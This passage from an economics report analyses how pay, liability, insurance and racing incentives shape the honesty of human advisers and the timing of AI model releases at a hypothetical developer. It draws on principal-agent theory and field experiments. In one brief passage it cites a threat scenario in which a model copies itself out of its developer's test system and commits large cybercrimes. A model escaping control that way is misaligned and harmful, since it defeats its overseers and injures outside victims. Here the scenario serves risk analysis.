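Ruth still has to know how biased Dana is. If Dana wants to release only five days early, the $2,000 allowance will lead her to release five days late.

### When the adviser hides good news

So far the worry has been that an adviser exaggerates how ready a model is, but staff sometimes have reasons to play down good news. Grenadier and Wang (2005) study contracts for effort and truthful reporting in one such case. An owner relies on a manager to look after an investment opportunity. Both can see the part of the project's value that moves with the market. Only the manager sees the other part, which is either high or low. He can make the high value more likely by working hard beforehand, and the owner can't observe his effort. If the value is high and he reports that it is low, he can keep the difference.

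The owner decides in advance what to pay after each report and how high the market must rise before the company invests. She pays extra for a good project. She also delays a project reported as poor longer than she should, which makes lying less attractive because a manager who passes off a good project as poor has to wait for his gain. With the β of 2.09 used earlier, raising the market level for poor projects by a fifth cuts the present value of that gain by nearly a third. Good projects go ahead on time, but the company bears the cost of starting poor ones late.

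The need to reward hard work can reduce this delay. If the work takes a lot of effort, the owner has to promise the manager a large reward for a good project to get him to do it. A large enough reward also removes his temptation to hide a good project, so poor projects can then go ahead on time too.

Like the manager, Dana and Imre have private knowledge, but they can't keep a model's hidden value for themselves. The nearest equivalent may be a product manager who understates demand to get a sales target she can easily beat.

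Imre might keep good news to himself for a different reason. Suppose he has a generous budget and a free hand during testing, and loses both once he says the model is ready. *Screening for Breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2021) studies situations like this. A breakthrough arrives at an unpredictable time, and only the agent sees it. He can prove that it has happened, but the principal's preferred use of it would leave him worse off. In one example, a team manager doesn't mention that a subordinate has learned a new skill, because headquarters would move the subordinate elsewhere.

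They found that the best schemes leave the agent indifferent at every moment between disclosing now and later. In the simplest case, the agent gets generous terms until a deadline and much less generous terms after it if he still has nothing to disclose. In other cases, the terms become less generous gradually. Unemployment benefits in Germany and France follow the first pattern, dropping from a generous payment to a low one at a deadline, while Italy tapers its benefits.

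Suppose Ruth sets Imre's deadline at week 20, and the comfortable arrangement is worth $2,000 a week more to him than the lean one. If the model is ready in week 12, he needs a $16,000 reward to say so at once, because he would gain that much by staying silent for eight more weeks (ignoring interest). If it is ready in week 18, he needs $4,000, and after the deadline he needs nothing extra.

The theory's central assumption that the agent can't use the breakthrough without the principal knowing fits releases well, since Imre can't release a model behind Ruth's back. Its assumption about proof fits less well. In the theory, nobody can disclose a breakthrough before it happens, but an evaluator who is about to lose his budget can sign off on unfinished tests. Curello and Sinander show that the agent doesn't need proof if the principal sees her own payoffs as they occur, because she can briefly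 try out his claim without losing much. Ruth could do this by giving the model to a few customers, but she would catch only faults that show up quickly. A deadline also wouldn't restrain Dana, who has no wish to hide that a model is ready.

Ruth has to keep her word as well. If she cuts Imre's budget in week 10 because she is impatient, he has less reason to trust any reward she promises him later.

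### Rewarding bad news

Bad news is harder to reward because the person who has it is often the person whose work went wrong. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, modelled a company that wants an employee to work hard and to warn it early if the work isn't going to succeed. The employee chooses how hard to work, which the company can't see. He then learns privately how likely the project is to succeed, and reports it. The company cancels the project or lets it run, and pays him.

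The best contract has three levels of pay. He gets the most if the project goes ahead and succeeds, the least if it goes ahead and fails, and an amount in between if the company cancels it on his advice. This middle payment serves the same purpose as Dana's $150,000 for saying "wait".

Early warning costs nothing extra if the company can act on it without affecting the outcome. Say Dana warns Ruth that the new model will probably disappoint customers, and Ruth responds only by licensing another company's model as a fallback. The launch still happens, Ruth still sees how it goes, and she can pay Dana according to the result. Dana loses nothing by having warned her. (This assumes Dana doesn't mind risk. If she did, paying her according to the outcome would itself be costly.)

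Cancelling is different because Ruth never finds out whether the model would have held up, so she loses her evidence of how hard Dana worked. Suppose a release gains the company $3 million if the model holds up and loses it $3 million if it doesn't. Dana can prepare the launch carelessly or carefully, and careful work takes evenings and weekends that she values at $20,000. After careless work, the chance that the model holds up is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After careful work, it is the higher of two such draws, which averages 67% instead of 50%. Only Dana knows the chance.

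If Ruth releases every time, a bonus of $120,000 for success is just enough to make Dana work carefully, because care adds a sixth to her chance of getting it. If Ruth cancels whenever the chance of success is below 50%, care is wasted on the launches she cancels anyway. Dana also needs a payment for admitting that the chance is low, and she can get that payment after careless work too. Ruth therefore has to double the bonus to keep her working carefully. The table applies Levitt and Snyder's formulas to these figures, and the pay it shows is in addition to Dana's salary.

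| Ruth's policy | Success | Cancelled | Failure | Company's average gain after pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only, cancel below 50% (Dana is careless) | $0 | $0 | $0 | $750,000 |
| Bonus, never cancel | $120,000 | – | $0 | $920,000 |
| Bonus, cancel below 50% | $240,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $1,080,000 |
| Bonus, cancel below 43% | $199,000 | $85,000 | $0 | $1,099,000 |

With a salary alone, Dana tells the truth because she has no reason to lie, but she doesn't work hard. The best policy is to cancel only below 43%. Ruth then releases some models with an expected loss of up to about $420,000, because canceling them would mean paying Dana more to work carefully. Levitt and Snyder prove that whenever the company wants hard work, it does best to let some losing projects run. Their calculation includes only the company's losses. If a failed release also hurts outsiders, they bear some of the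 harm from keeping Dana motivated this way.

Ruth may not be able to stick to the 43% cutoff. When Dana reports a chance of 45%, Ruth will want to cancel, and Dana will expect it. In this example the company would lose only about $19,000 on average. But if careful work cost Dana $60,000 instead of $20,000, and Ruth couldn't stop herself from cancelling below 50%, the company would average $740,000 by asking for early warnings and $760,000 by never asking. Levitt and Snyder found that a company in this position may give up on hearing bad news altogether.

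Ruth could solve the problem by letting Dana decide whether to cancel, at the same rates of pay. Paid $199,000 for success and $85,000 for cancelling, Dana cancels when the chance of success is below 43%, exactly as Ruth wants. Levitt and Snyder also suggest that it may help if the boss is too busy to interfere.

In Grenadier and Wang's model, the manager is tempted to pass off a good project as a poor one, so a bigger reward for good projects makes him both work harder and report honestly. Dana is tempted to pass off a poor launch as a good one, so a bigger bonus for success strengthens the temptation even though it rewards effort. Dana's situation seems closer to a release decision.

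Most release decisions are about whether to delay a model, not whether to cancel it, so Ruth eventually sees a result. But she still can't tell whether the model succeeded because Dana prepared it well or because it got six more weeks of repairs. Levitt and Snyder expect a weaker version of the same trade-off whenever the boss steps in, for example by adding staff to a project.

The trade-off disappears for someone who had no part in building the model. Imre isn't paid for its quality, so Ruth can give him a flat salary and lose nothing when he reports a fault. Levitt and Snyder make this point about independent auditors and outside consultants. They add that an auditor who later finds he has missed something has a reason to hide it. Imre will have the same reason if he passes a version that turns out to be faulty, which is an argument for having someone else examine the next one.

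They also mention a simpler way to get an honest warning, which is to make the person share the risk. An airline mechanic who has to fly with the passengers has a reason to report faults. Shares that Dana can't sell until the model has been in use for a year would have a similar effect, at least for faults that cost the company money within the year.

### Who pays for the testing

Ruth could also share the cost of finding out whether a model is ready. In *Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022), a principal asks an agent to examine options, each of which costs something to examine, and propose one or more of them. She can accept or reject the proposal but can't pay him for it, and he may prefer different options than she does. One of the paper's examples is a company that uses a recruitment agency to find a job candidate.

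How much the principal can guarantee herself depends on how she and the agent split the cost of the search. Unless each option has only two possible outcomes, splitting the cost of every option in the same proportion means that no rule guarantees her a fixed fraction of what she would have got by searching herself, and in the worst cases her loss grows with the number of options. She does no better by paying for the whole search, because an agent who searches for free has no reason to economise. But she can guarantee herself a fixed fraction if she sets the split separately for each option in advance. For example, a company hiring through an agency might pay most of the cost of interviewing promising candidates and have the agency pay most of the cost of interviewing unpromising ones.

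This concerns which option to choose, so it doesn't directly address release dates. It could apply to a choice among safeguards, or among several trained versions of a model. Ruth might pay in full for tests of the safeguards she thinks most promising, and make the product team fund the rest from its own budget. Bechtel and colleagues also assume that the agent can't misreport what he finds. That is reasonable if Ruth can rerun a test, but not if the result depends on the agent's judgement. They don't account for options losing value while the agent searches, and that loss is the main drawback of testing for an AI developer in a race with competitors.

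### Paying for speed when nobody measures safety

In the bonus example, Dana's work varied only in whether she was careful or careless. Real staff divide their time among several kinds of work, some much easier to measure than others. Anyone can check whether a launch was early, but it's hard to know how thoroughly someone looked for faults they didn't find.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed how this can make a bonus backfire. Suppose an engineer, Leila, will work 40 hours a week for her salary and doesn't mind how she spends them. Without a bonus, she spends 25 hours preparing the launch and 15 looking for faults. Ruth then offers her $1,000 for each day by which the launch beats its target. Only launch work now earns Leila extra money, so she moves all 15 hours to it. To get her to look for faults again, Ruth would have to make an hour of either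 kind of work earn Leila the same. She could pay for each fault that Leila reports, but Leila might then report dozens of trivial ones.

The best bonus for speed may therefore be zero, even though Ruth can measure speed perfectly and Leila would respond to the money. Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed this to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well.

Two of the conditions hold at an AI developer. Launch work and testing compete for the same hours, and many engineers will look for faults without a bonus. The assumption that Leila doesn't mind how she spends her time is less realistic, since an engineer who cares about safety would give up fewer than 15 hours. The model covers what staff do rather than what they say, but a bonus for speed can also make honest advice less reliable. If Leila has hardly looked for faults, she can truthfully tell Ruth that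 she has found no serious ones.

A fixed salary doesn't remove the incentive if Leila also holds shares she can sell soon after the launch, because the shares reward speed too.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to divide the work so that each person's tasks are about equally easy to measure. Ruth can then give Dana a strong bonus for the launch and pay Imre a flat salary to look for faults, without the bonus drawing effort away from testing. The arrangement fails if Imre reports to Dana, because her bonus then gives her a reason to cut his team's time for testing.

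## Theory: why harms spread across the public are poorly priced

Every payment scheme in the previous section is meant to produce the release date Ruth would choose if she knew what her staff know. Even if one worked perfectly, that date could still be too early for everyone else, because some of the losses a release may cause fall on people other than Ruth, her staff and her shareholders.

### Honest advice and a bad date

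Ruth's company is worth $1 trillion, and Leila, the engineer, holds $5 million of its shares. The company could release its new model on 1 March or 1 April. A March release would add 0.5% to the company's value, but it would also carry a 0.1% chance of a disaster that wipes out the company and costs people outside it $10 trillion. Another month of repairs would remove that risk. Most of the company's value lies in future profits and in staff who can leave, so the victims would recover very little.

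| | Gain from a March release | Expected loss | Highest risk at which March still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | $25,000 | $5,000 | 0.5% |
| The company | $5 billion | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| The public | – | $10 billion | none |
| Everyone together | $5 billion | $11 billion | about 0.05% |

Leila recommends March without exaggerating. She owns 0.0005% of the company and takes that share of its gains and losses, so her bias is zero. Ruth would also choose March if she knew everything Leila knows. This is truthful timing, and on average it leaves society as a whole $6 billion worse off.

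At any risk of disaster between about 0.05% and 0.5%, an early release is good for the shareholders but bad overall. If the disaster would cost the public $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the first two rows of the table would not change.

### Customers and strangers

A company has some reason to avoid harming its customers even if nobody can sue it, since customers who expect a product to fail will pay less for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economics of accidents and finds that market pressure partly substitutes for liability when the victims are customers, though less so when they can't see how safe the product is. One of Trout's examples is a business whose systems shut down because an AI coding agent introduced a bug. That business can change suppliers. He contrasts this with a model that copies itself out of its developer's test system and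 commits large cybercrimes. Those victims never bought anything from the developer, so they can't take their business elsewhere. The company bears external harm like this only as far as the law or its own conscience makes it.

Developers don't bear even their customers' losses in full. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each business over the fee. Only the businesses pay for accidents. Suppose extra training would cost the supplier $6 million and save the businesses $10 million. If the supplier can bargain for only half of that saving, it would lose $1 million on the training, so it doesn't do it. The supplier may therefore spend less on safety than would maximise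 the industry's total profit.

The businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise that total, because each one takes sales from its competitors when its own accidents become rarer. Making the supplier liable changes little in the model, since the supplier passes the cost on in its fees. A legal minimum level of safety raises spending, though a strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy covers small errors such as bad advice or offensive replies, but not catastrophes.

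*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) deals more directly with release timing. It models attackers and defenders who may have access to different generations of AI, and examines how long defenders should have a new model before its general release. The developer weighs its own cost of delay against the defenders' welfare, so the head start it chooses can be shorter than the best one for society. The paper doesn't reliably estimate that gap in weeks, because its timings are based on average repair times by industry and it assumes an attacker who cares only about doing damage.

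### More harm than the company can pay for

Suppose a court held Ruth's company responsible for the whole $10 trillion. The company would be bankrupt long before it had paid. Lawyers and economists call a party judgment-proof if it has too little to pay for the harm it causes, a problem that the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. If a harm of size h has probability p and the company has assets A, its expected loss is:

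p × min(h, A)

A company that could pay for all the damage would wait whenever the risk was above 0.05%. Ruth's company waits only when the risk is above 0.5%, so it accepts up to ten times as much risk. A smaller company would take the same risk for a smaller gain. If a company worth $100 billion also gained 0.5% of its value by releasing in March, it would accept a 0.5% risk of the same disaster for $500 million.

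Limited liability also protects Leila. Shareholders can usually lose only what they invested, so she can lose her shares, but the victims can't take her house.

Trout considers $20 billion the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay for a harm of that size from their own resources and that most AI start-ups probably couldn't, but he was unsure about OpenAI. He used valuations from 2025, and the largest start-ups are now worth several times as much, so they may be able to pay $20 billion, though no company could pay $10 trillion.

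Being judgment-proof doesn't always make a company careless. The company would lose its money in a bankruptcy anyway, so precautions effectively cost it less than the amount it spends on them. But this discount is only as large as the chance of bankruptcy. If that chance is 0.1%, the discount is a tenth of a cent per dollar spent, so it hardly matters for rare disasters.

### Harm that comes late or can't be traced

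So far the example has assumed that Leila keeps her shares until any disaster would have happened. Suppose instead that any disaster is equally likely to come in each of the five years after release, and that she can sell all her shares after the first year. Her expected loss falls from $5,000 to $1,000, and she would now favour March at any risk up to 2.5%, so her advice no longer suits even the company.

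This depends on the buyers not knowing about the danger. If they knew, they would pay about $4,000 less for her shares, and she would bear the whole loss.

The company can correct this by making her hold the shares for five years or by adding a clawback like the one in Dana's contract. Either would bring her back to the company's figure of 0.5%, but it can't make her count a loss that the company doesn't bear.

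Managers are in a similar position, though they sell nothing. According to sociological studies of industrial disasters that Trout draws on, it's hard to hold managers to account for very rare accidents because they hold a post for a few years and answer for quarterly results. Suppose that every quarter for five years, a manager approves a release with a 0.1% chance of disaster. She has a 98% chance of getting through all twenty releases without one. If she does, her record and bonus will look the same as those of a colleague who took no such risks.

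Some harms come to light, but nobody can show whose model caused them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that outsiders can't see how a developer managed its risks, so they struggle to connect a harm to a particular design choice. It adds that responsibility is spread across the developer, the firms that build applications on the model, the firms that deploy those applications and the users. If victims had only a one-in-four chance of proving that Ruth's company was responsible, and the company survived if they failed, its expected loss would fall to $250 million. It would then release in March at any risk up to 2%.

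A developer is also less likely to be held responsible for a harm spread thinly across many people. Suppose criminals use several companies' models to write convincing messages and take $200 each from a million people. The total is $200 million, but few people would hire a lawyer over $200, and those who did would have to find out which model wrote the message. A single customer who lost $200 million would call the developer the same day.

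### A danger shared with rivals

A disaster at one AI company could also ruin its competitors. If Ruth's company has two rivals of the same size and the disaster would destroy all three companies, a March release costs the rivals' shareholders an expected $2 billion, and Ruth ignores that as well. Meanwhile, the first company to release may take most of the market.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for three companies, focusing on how fast they develop AI, which limits how soon they can release it. The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses the best human experts. Each company chooses what share of its computing power goes to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys all three companies' stakes. One company wins a prize equal to half of the total at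 stake, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning it.

Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a company accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the period. If r is the monthly discount rate, N the number of companies, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds, and π the prize's share of the total, the answers are:

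Common rule for all companies: r

One company on its own: Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, a month of delay costs only the postponement of profits, which Gan sets at 0.25%, so the delay is worthwhile if it removes at least that much danger. A company acting alone has the same cost but cares only about its own third of the stakes, so the delay must remove three times as much danger, or 0.75%. Delay also gives its rivals a better chance at the prize, which adds 7.5% to the danger it must remove. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure for the common rule.

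With these numbers, the three companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one company slows to the common pace, the others cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

On average, the prize matters more than the shared danger here, but its share depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule, while removing it after the shared danger closes only 39%. The two reinforce each other, because a company that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the figures are 69% and 20%, and the shared danger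 becomes the larger cause on average.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ, the effect of a head start, so that the companies would choose the speed he had assumed. No value of κ gives that result if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The results are therefore not a forecast. He also leaves out losses to anyone except the companies, so the common rule suits their owners, who in this model accept a 6% chance of catastrophe, while people outside the companies would presumably want a lower one.

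Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed in September 2026 to internal controls and outside audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so the companies still race in the model. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Part of the gain would be lost because safer companies race harder.

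*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a starker result. It models two players racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and finds that a bigger catastrophe doesn't make either of them more cautious. A much simplified version shows why. Suppose the first to deploy wins $1 trillion if all goes well, the second gets nothing, and there is a 60% chance of a disaster that costs each of them $1 trillion.

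| | Disaster costs each $1 trillion | Disaster costs each $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result of going first | −$0.2 trillion | −$0.8 trillion |
| Expected result of going second | −$0.6 trillion | −$1.2 trillion |
| Advantage of going first | $0.4 trillion | $0.4 trillion |

The player who waits suffers the disaster anyway, so its size doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each prefers going first to going second. The range of conditions in which this happens, which Tan calls the "suicide region", widens as the disaster gets worse.

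The argument assumes that the rival will deploy whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop that assumption and get nearly the opposite result. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each sees what the other does. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it may become more likely as that gap grows.

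If racing makes each firm's profit grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half of racing speed, keeping pace with safety gives growth of 5%. Both firms then do better by keeping pace if racing carries a yearly hazard above 5%. In general, this threshold is the growth from racing multiplied by (1 − g), where g is the speed of safety as a fraction of racing speed. When the hazard is well above the threshold, the firms hold back without government intervention because neither gains by breaking away. When it is only somewhat above, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is below, they race.

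Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own profits, and note that firms that cared about losses to society would find restraint easier. This omission matters a lot for the case in the table. If every month of racing carried the 0.1% chance in Leila's example, the hazard would be about 1.2% a year. At that rate, on the figures above, the firms would race even though the public stands to lose ten times as much as either firm.

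The two papers differ mainly on whether a company that holds back can expect its rival to do the same. Rivals can see a public release within hours but can't easily see internal deployment. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a while, since the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Tan's assumptions therefore seem closer to the conditions of internal deployment, and Fudenberg and Koh's to those of public release.

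### Reputation and share price

One reply is that a company that harms the public loses customers and staff, and its share price falls. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists reputation first among the commercial reasons for safety research. A developer known for safety probably recruits and sells more easily, and it avoids the damage of a large incident.

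For small, visible harms this may be more than enough. If a chatbot insults a celebrity, the harm might amount to $10,000, while the embarrassment might take $1 billion off the company's value. Ruth would then delay a release for longer than the public would want. But a company can't lose more than it is worth from damage to its reputation, so this penalty has the same ceiling as a lawsuit. It also requires people to know which company was at fault.

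The companies' published research seems to fit this pattern. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They classed 31 as work on improving human feedback, the kind of training that stops chatbots from offending users. They classed none as work on the risks of many AI systems interacting, where blame would be hard to assign. Concern for reputation is only one possible explanation, because human feedback also makes a product more useful and the companies may have done work they didn't publish.

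A serious accident would also harm competitors. Trout argues that an AI equivalent of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could devastate the whole industry. Each company would like the others to prevent such an accident.

The share price also cannot reflect a 0.1% chance of disaster unless investors know about it, and the people who know are Leila and her colleagues.

### Staff are members of the public too

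Leila will also suffer if the disaster happens. A $10 trillion loss spread evenly over eight billion people is $1,250 each. A 0.1% chance of losing $1,250 is an expected loss of $1.25, which won't outweigh $25,000.

The calculation changes if the disaster would kill everyone. Suppose Leila would give up $10,000 to avoid a 0.1% chance of dying, which is roughly in line with the values American regulators use, and the same amount to spare her partner and each of their two children that risk. That makes $40,000, so she should recommend April. But if she believes a rival will release an equally dangerous model in March anyway, Tan's argument applies to her family too, and waiting doesn't protect them.

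Her conscience gives her a stronger reason to wait than her own safety does. An early release gains her $20,000 after her expected loss on the shares, and costs strangers an expected $10 billion. She will prefer April if she would give up as little as $2 to spare strangers a loss of $1 million, as most people would. This holds even if she has little influence. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that Ruth follows her advice, her expected gain and the expected harm to strangers both fall to a tenth. The consequences of annoying her manager don't shrink, however, and may matter more to her than the shares.

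The more shares someone holds, the more generous they have to be. With $50 million in shares, she would have to value each $1 million of strangers' losses at $20. Someone with $10 billion in shares would have to value it at $4,000. Long-held shares bring Imre's preferred date closer to the company's, but for harms like this one they would move it further from the public's. A board that wants its safety staff to speak up for outsiders therefore has a reason to pay them mostly in salary.

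Leila also has to believe the 0.1%, and $20,000 is a reason to doubt it.

Ruth may not listen to an adviser who counts harm to outsiders, either. Such an adviser is biased toward a later release, and in the model of Grenadier and colleagues Ruth ignores anyone whose bias is larger than the company's own cost of release. She would therefore ignore an adviser who counted the public's loss in full, unless this release costs the company more than $10 billion. An adviser who counted only a small part of that loss would keep her influence and delay the release a little.

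### Charging for the risk in advance

The company couldn't pay $10 trillion after a disaster, but a government could charge it the expected harm of a March release, $10 billion, in advance. Ruth would then choose April. Tan similarly concludes that liability has to penalise the unsafe deployment itself, because after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue or to pay. In his model, the penalty has to match both players' combined loss to remove the suicide region. He also suggests making the winner share the prize, which weakens the reason to go first.

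Someone then has to estimate the risk. If the regulator thinks it is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the charge is $1 billion and Ruth releases in March.

Trout examines whether insurers, whose business is estimating risk, could price harms spread across the public. The company pays a premium now for a loss that may never come, and a good insurer lowers the premium if the company takes more care. Because the premium comes out of this year's budget, a manager on a three-year posting will notice it. Insurers can also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund because its rivals would benefit too. The drawback is moral hazard, since an insured company has less to lose. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's checks outweigh this effect.

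Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that firms with too few assets take less care and that compulsory insurance can help. He expects it to help less with the biggest AI developers, because they could already pay a claim as large as an insurer would cover. In Ruth's case, a policy covering $20 billion against a 0.1% risk would cost about $20 million before the insurer's expenses, which is too little to delay a release worth $5 billion.

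Existing insurance policies do even less. According to Trout, almost all exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and insurers had begun to add exclusions for AI. He proposes that governments require cover for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, ideally from one specialised insurer owned jointly by the developers. A company could not meet the requirement with an insurer it had set up for itself. A joint insurer would give each developer a financial reason to check the others' safety, which is perhaps the most useful part of the idea. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund the research.

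### What delay costs the public

The table unrealistically shows no gain for the public. Customers usually get more out of a product than they pay for it, and other people benefit from the medicines or software that customers make with it. The company doesn't count those benefits when it sets the date. If having the model a month sooner is worth more than $6 billion to people outside the company, March is the right date.

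For some models, the benefits missing from the company's calculation will be larger than the missing harms, and the company will release too late. A cheap model that helps nurses in poor countries diagnose infections might save many lives but earn almost nothing. One wrong diagnosis could bring a lawsuit and a week of bad headlines, so Ruth has little reason to hurry the release.

There is a case for capping liability. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses giving AI agents a corporate form so that someone can be held to account for what they do, describes ordinary limited liability as a kind of subsidy for starting businesses, with benefits for society. It adds that courts can already hold a company's owners liable in some circumstances.

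Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates what customers lose when a developer does more for safety. Slowing research hurts them in two ways, because it delays both better models and the day when the developer needs less computing power for research and can use it to serve them. The developer could instead leave research alone and take the computing power for safety from customers now. In his example, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have had during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the developer spends more of that computing power on safety early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder case, without delaying any model. So a developer may be able to reduce some of the risk without postponing a release. These figures are based on the same illustrative scenario as his racing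 model.

Economists also disagree about whether going slowly is safer. Gan points to work in which gradual adoption is best because society learns about the dangers over time, and to other work in which people learn mainly by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. A third line of research shows that faster progress can reduce total risk if a lack of progress is also dangerous, as it would be if a better model could prevent a pandemic.

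In Gan's racing model, delay reduces the danger only because safety research continues in the meantime. When he removes that learning, an extra month means another month of exposure, and the racing companies would not slow down, nor would a common rule require them to. Likewise, Ruth's waiting from March to April is worth $10 billion to the public only because the engineers spend the month on repairs. If she postpones the release but moves them to the next model, the 0.1% chance is still there in April, and everyone has gone a month without the model.

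## Experiments: does changing pay or reporting lines change what advisers say?

Economic models of advice assume that advisers slant their advice when they gain from it, and many assume that the listener knows how far to correct for this. Researchers have tested both ideas by randomly changing advisers' pay or what listeners know about it. Their experiments involved pollution auditors, bank loan officers and laboratory participants, so the results do not apply directly to the staff of an AI developer.

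### Auditors the factory didn't choose

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories with high pollution potential had to send the state regulator an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement over two years, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

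Under the existing system, an auditor was meant to visit each factory three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney. Doing this properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, roughly $500, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new arrangement. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported. Engineering colleges then made unannounced return visits to check a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the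 auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also revisited some plants that still had the old arrangement, without telling the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. A dishonest auditor would want readings in this range because they pass without looking suspiciously low.

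| Readings just under the limit | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the return visits | 19% | 14% |

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the return visits found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' findings. The new arrangement cut that gap to about 5 points.

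Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firms reported readings within the limits 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new arrangement. More honest firms joining the scheme can't explain that difference.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties mostly for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times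 the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a reading exceeded the limit by less than 50%. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old arrangement. It shrinks to 0.11 when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, although other samples from the same plants suggest that the extreme readings were real.

If the same holds at an AI developer, a more honest test report will make the product team fix a fault only when the team expects Ruth to act on it.

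### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the new arrangement got all the changes at once, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who gets higher pay but no checks can pocket the extra money. If there are checks but the factory still picks the auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And an auditor assigned at random will still invent readings if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking them.

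There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the scheme rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after falling through the first year. But something else may have changed at the same time. Audit firms that the colleges had recently checked at one plant also reported more accurately at plants under the old arrangement, perhaps because the firms realised that checks could happen there too.

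The Gujarat experiment tested several changes together, so it doesn't prove that paying evaluators from a central pool is enough to make them honest. Similarly, a developer that moved Imre's team out of the product division, so that he answered to the board, would be copying one part of a package that also included repeat measurements and a fee large enough to pay for the work. Moving him might be enough, but the experiment didn't test that change on its own.

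The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### Paying loan officers for volume or for results

A bank loan officer's job resembles Dana's or Imre's in one way. The officer reads a file and says whether the loan should go ahead, and the bank bears most of the loss if the answer is wrong. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, and had them make more than 14,000 decisions on real applications from small businesses. A bank had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. The officers saw only what the bank had known at the time.

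Each session had six files. Four borrowers had kept up their payments, one had defaulted, and the bank had refused the sixth. The officers didn't know this mix. The researchers randomly assigned each officer a pay scheme for the session. The first three columns of figures below give the pay per file in rupees, and the last two give what an officer would earn in a whole session, with the refused application counted as a bad loan.

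| Scheme | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Declined | Approve all six unread | Judge all six correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Results pay | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Volume pay | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 | 80 |

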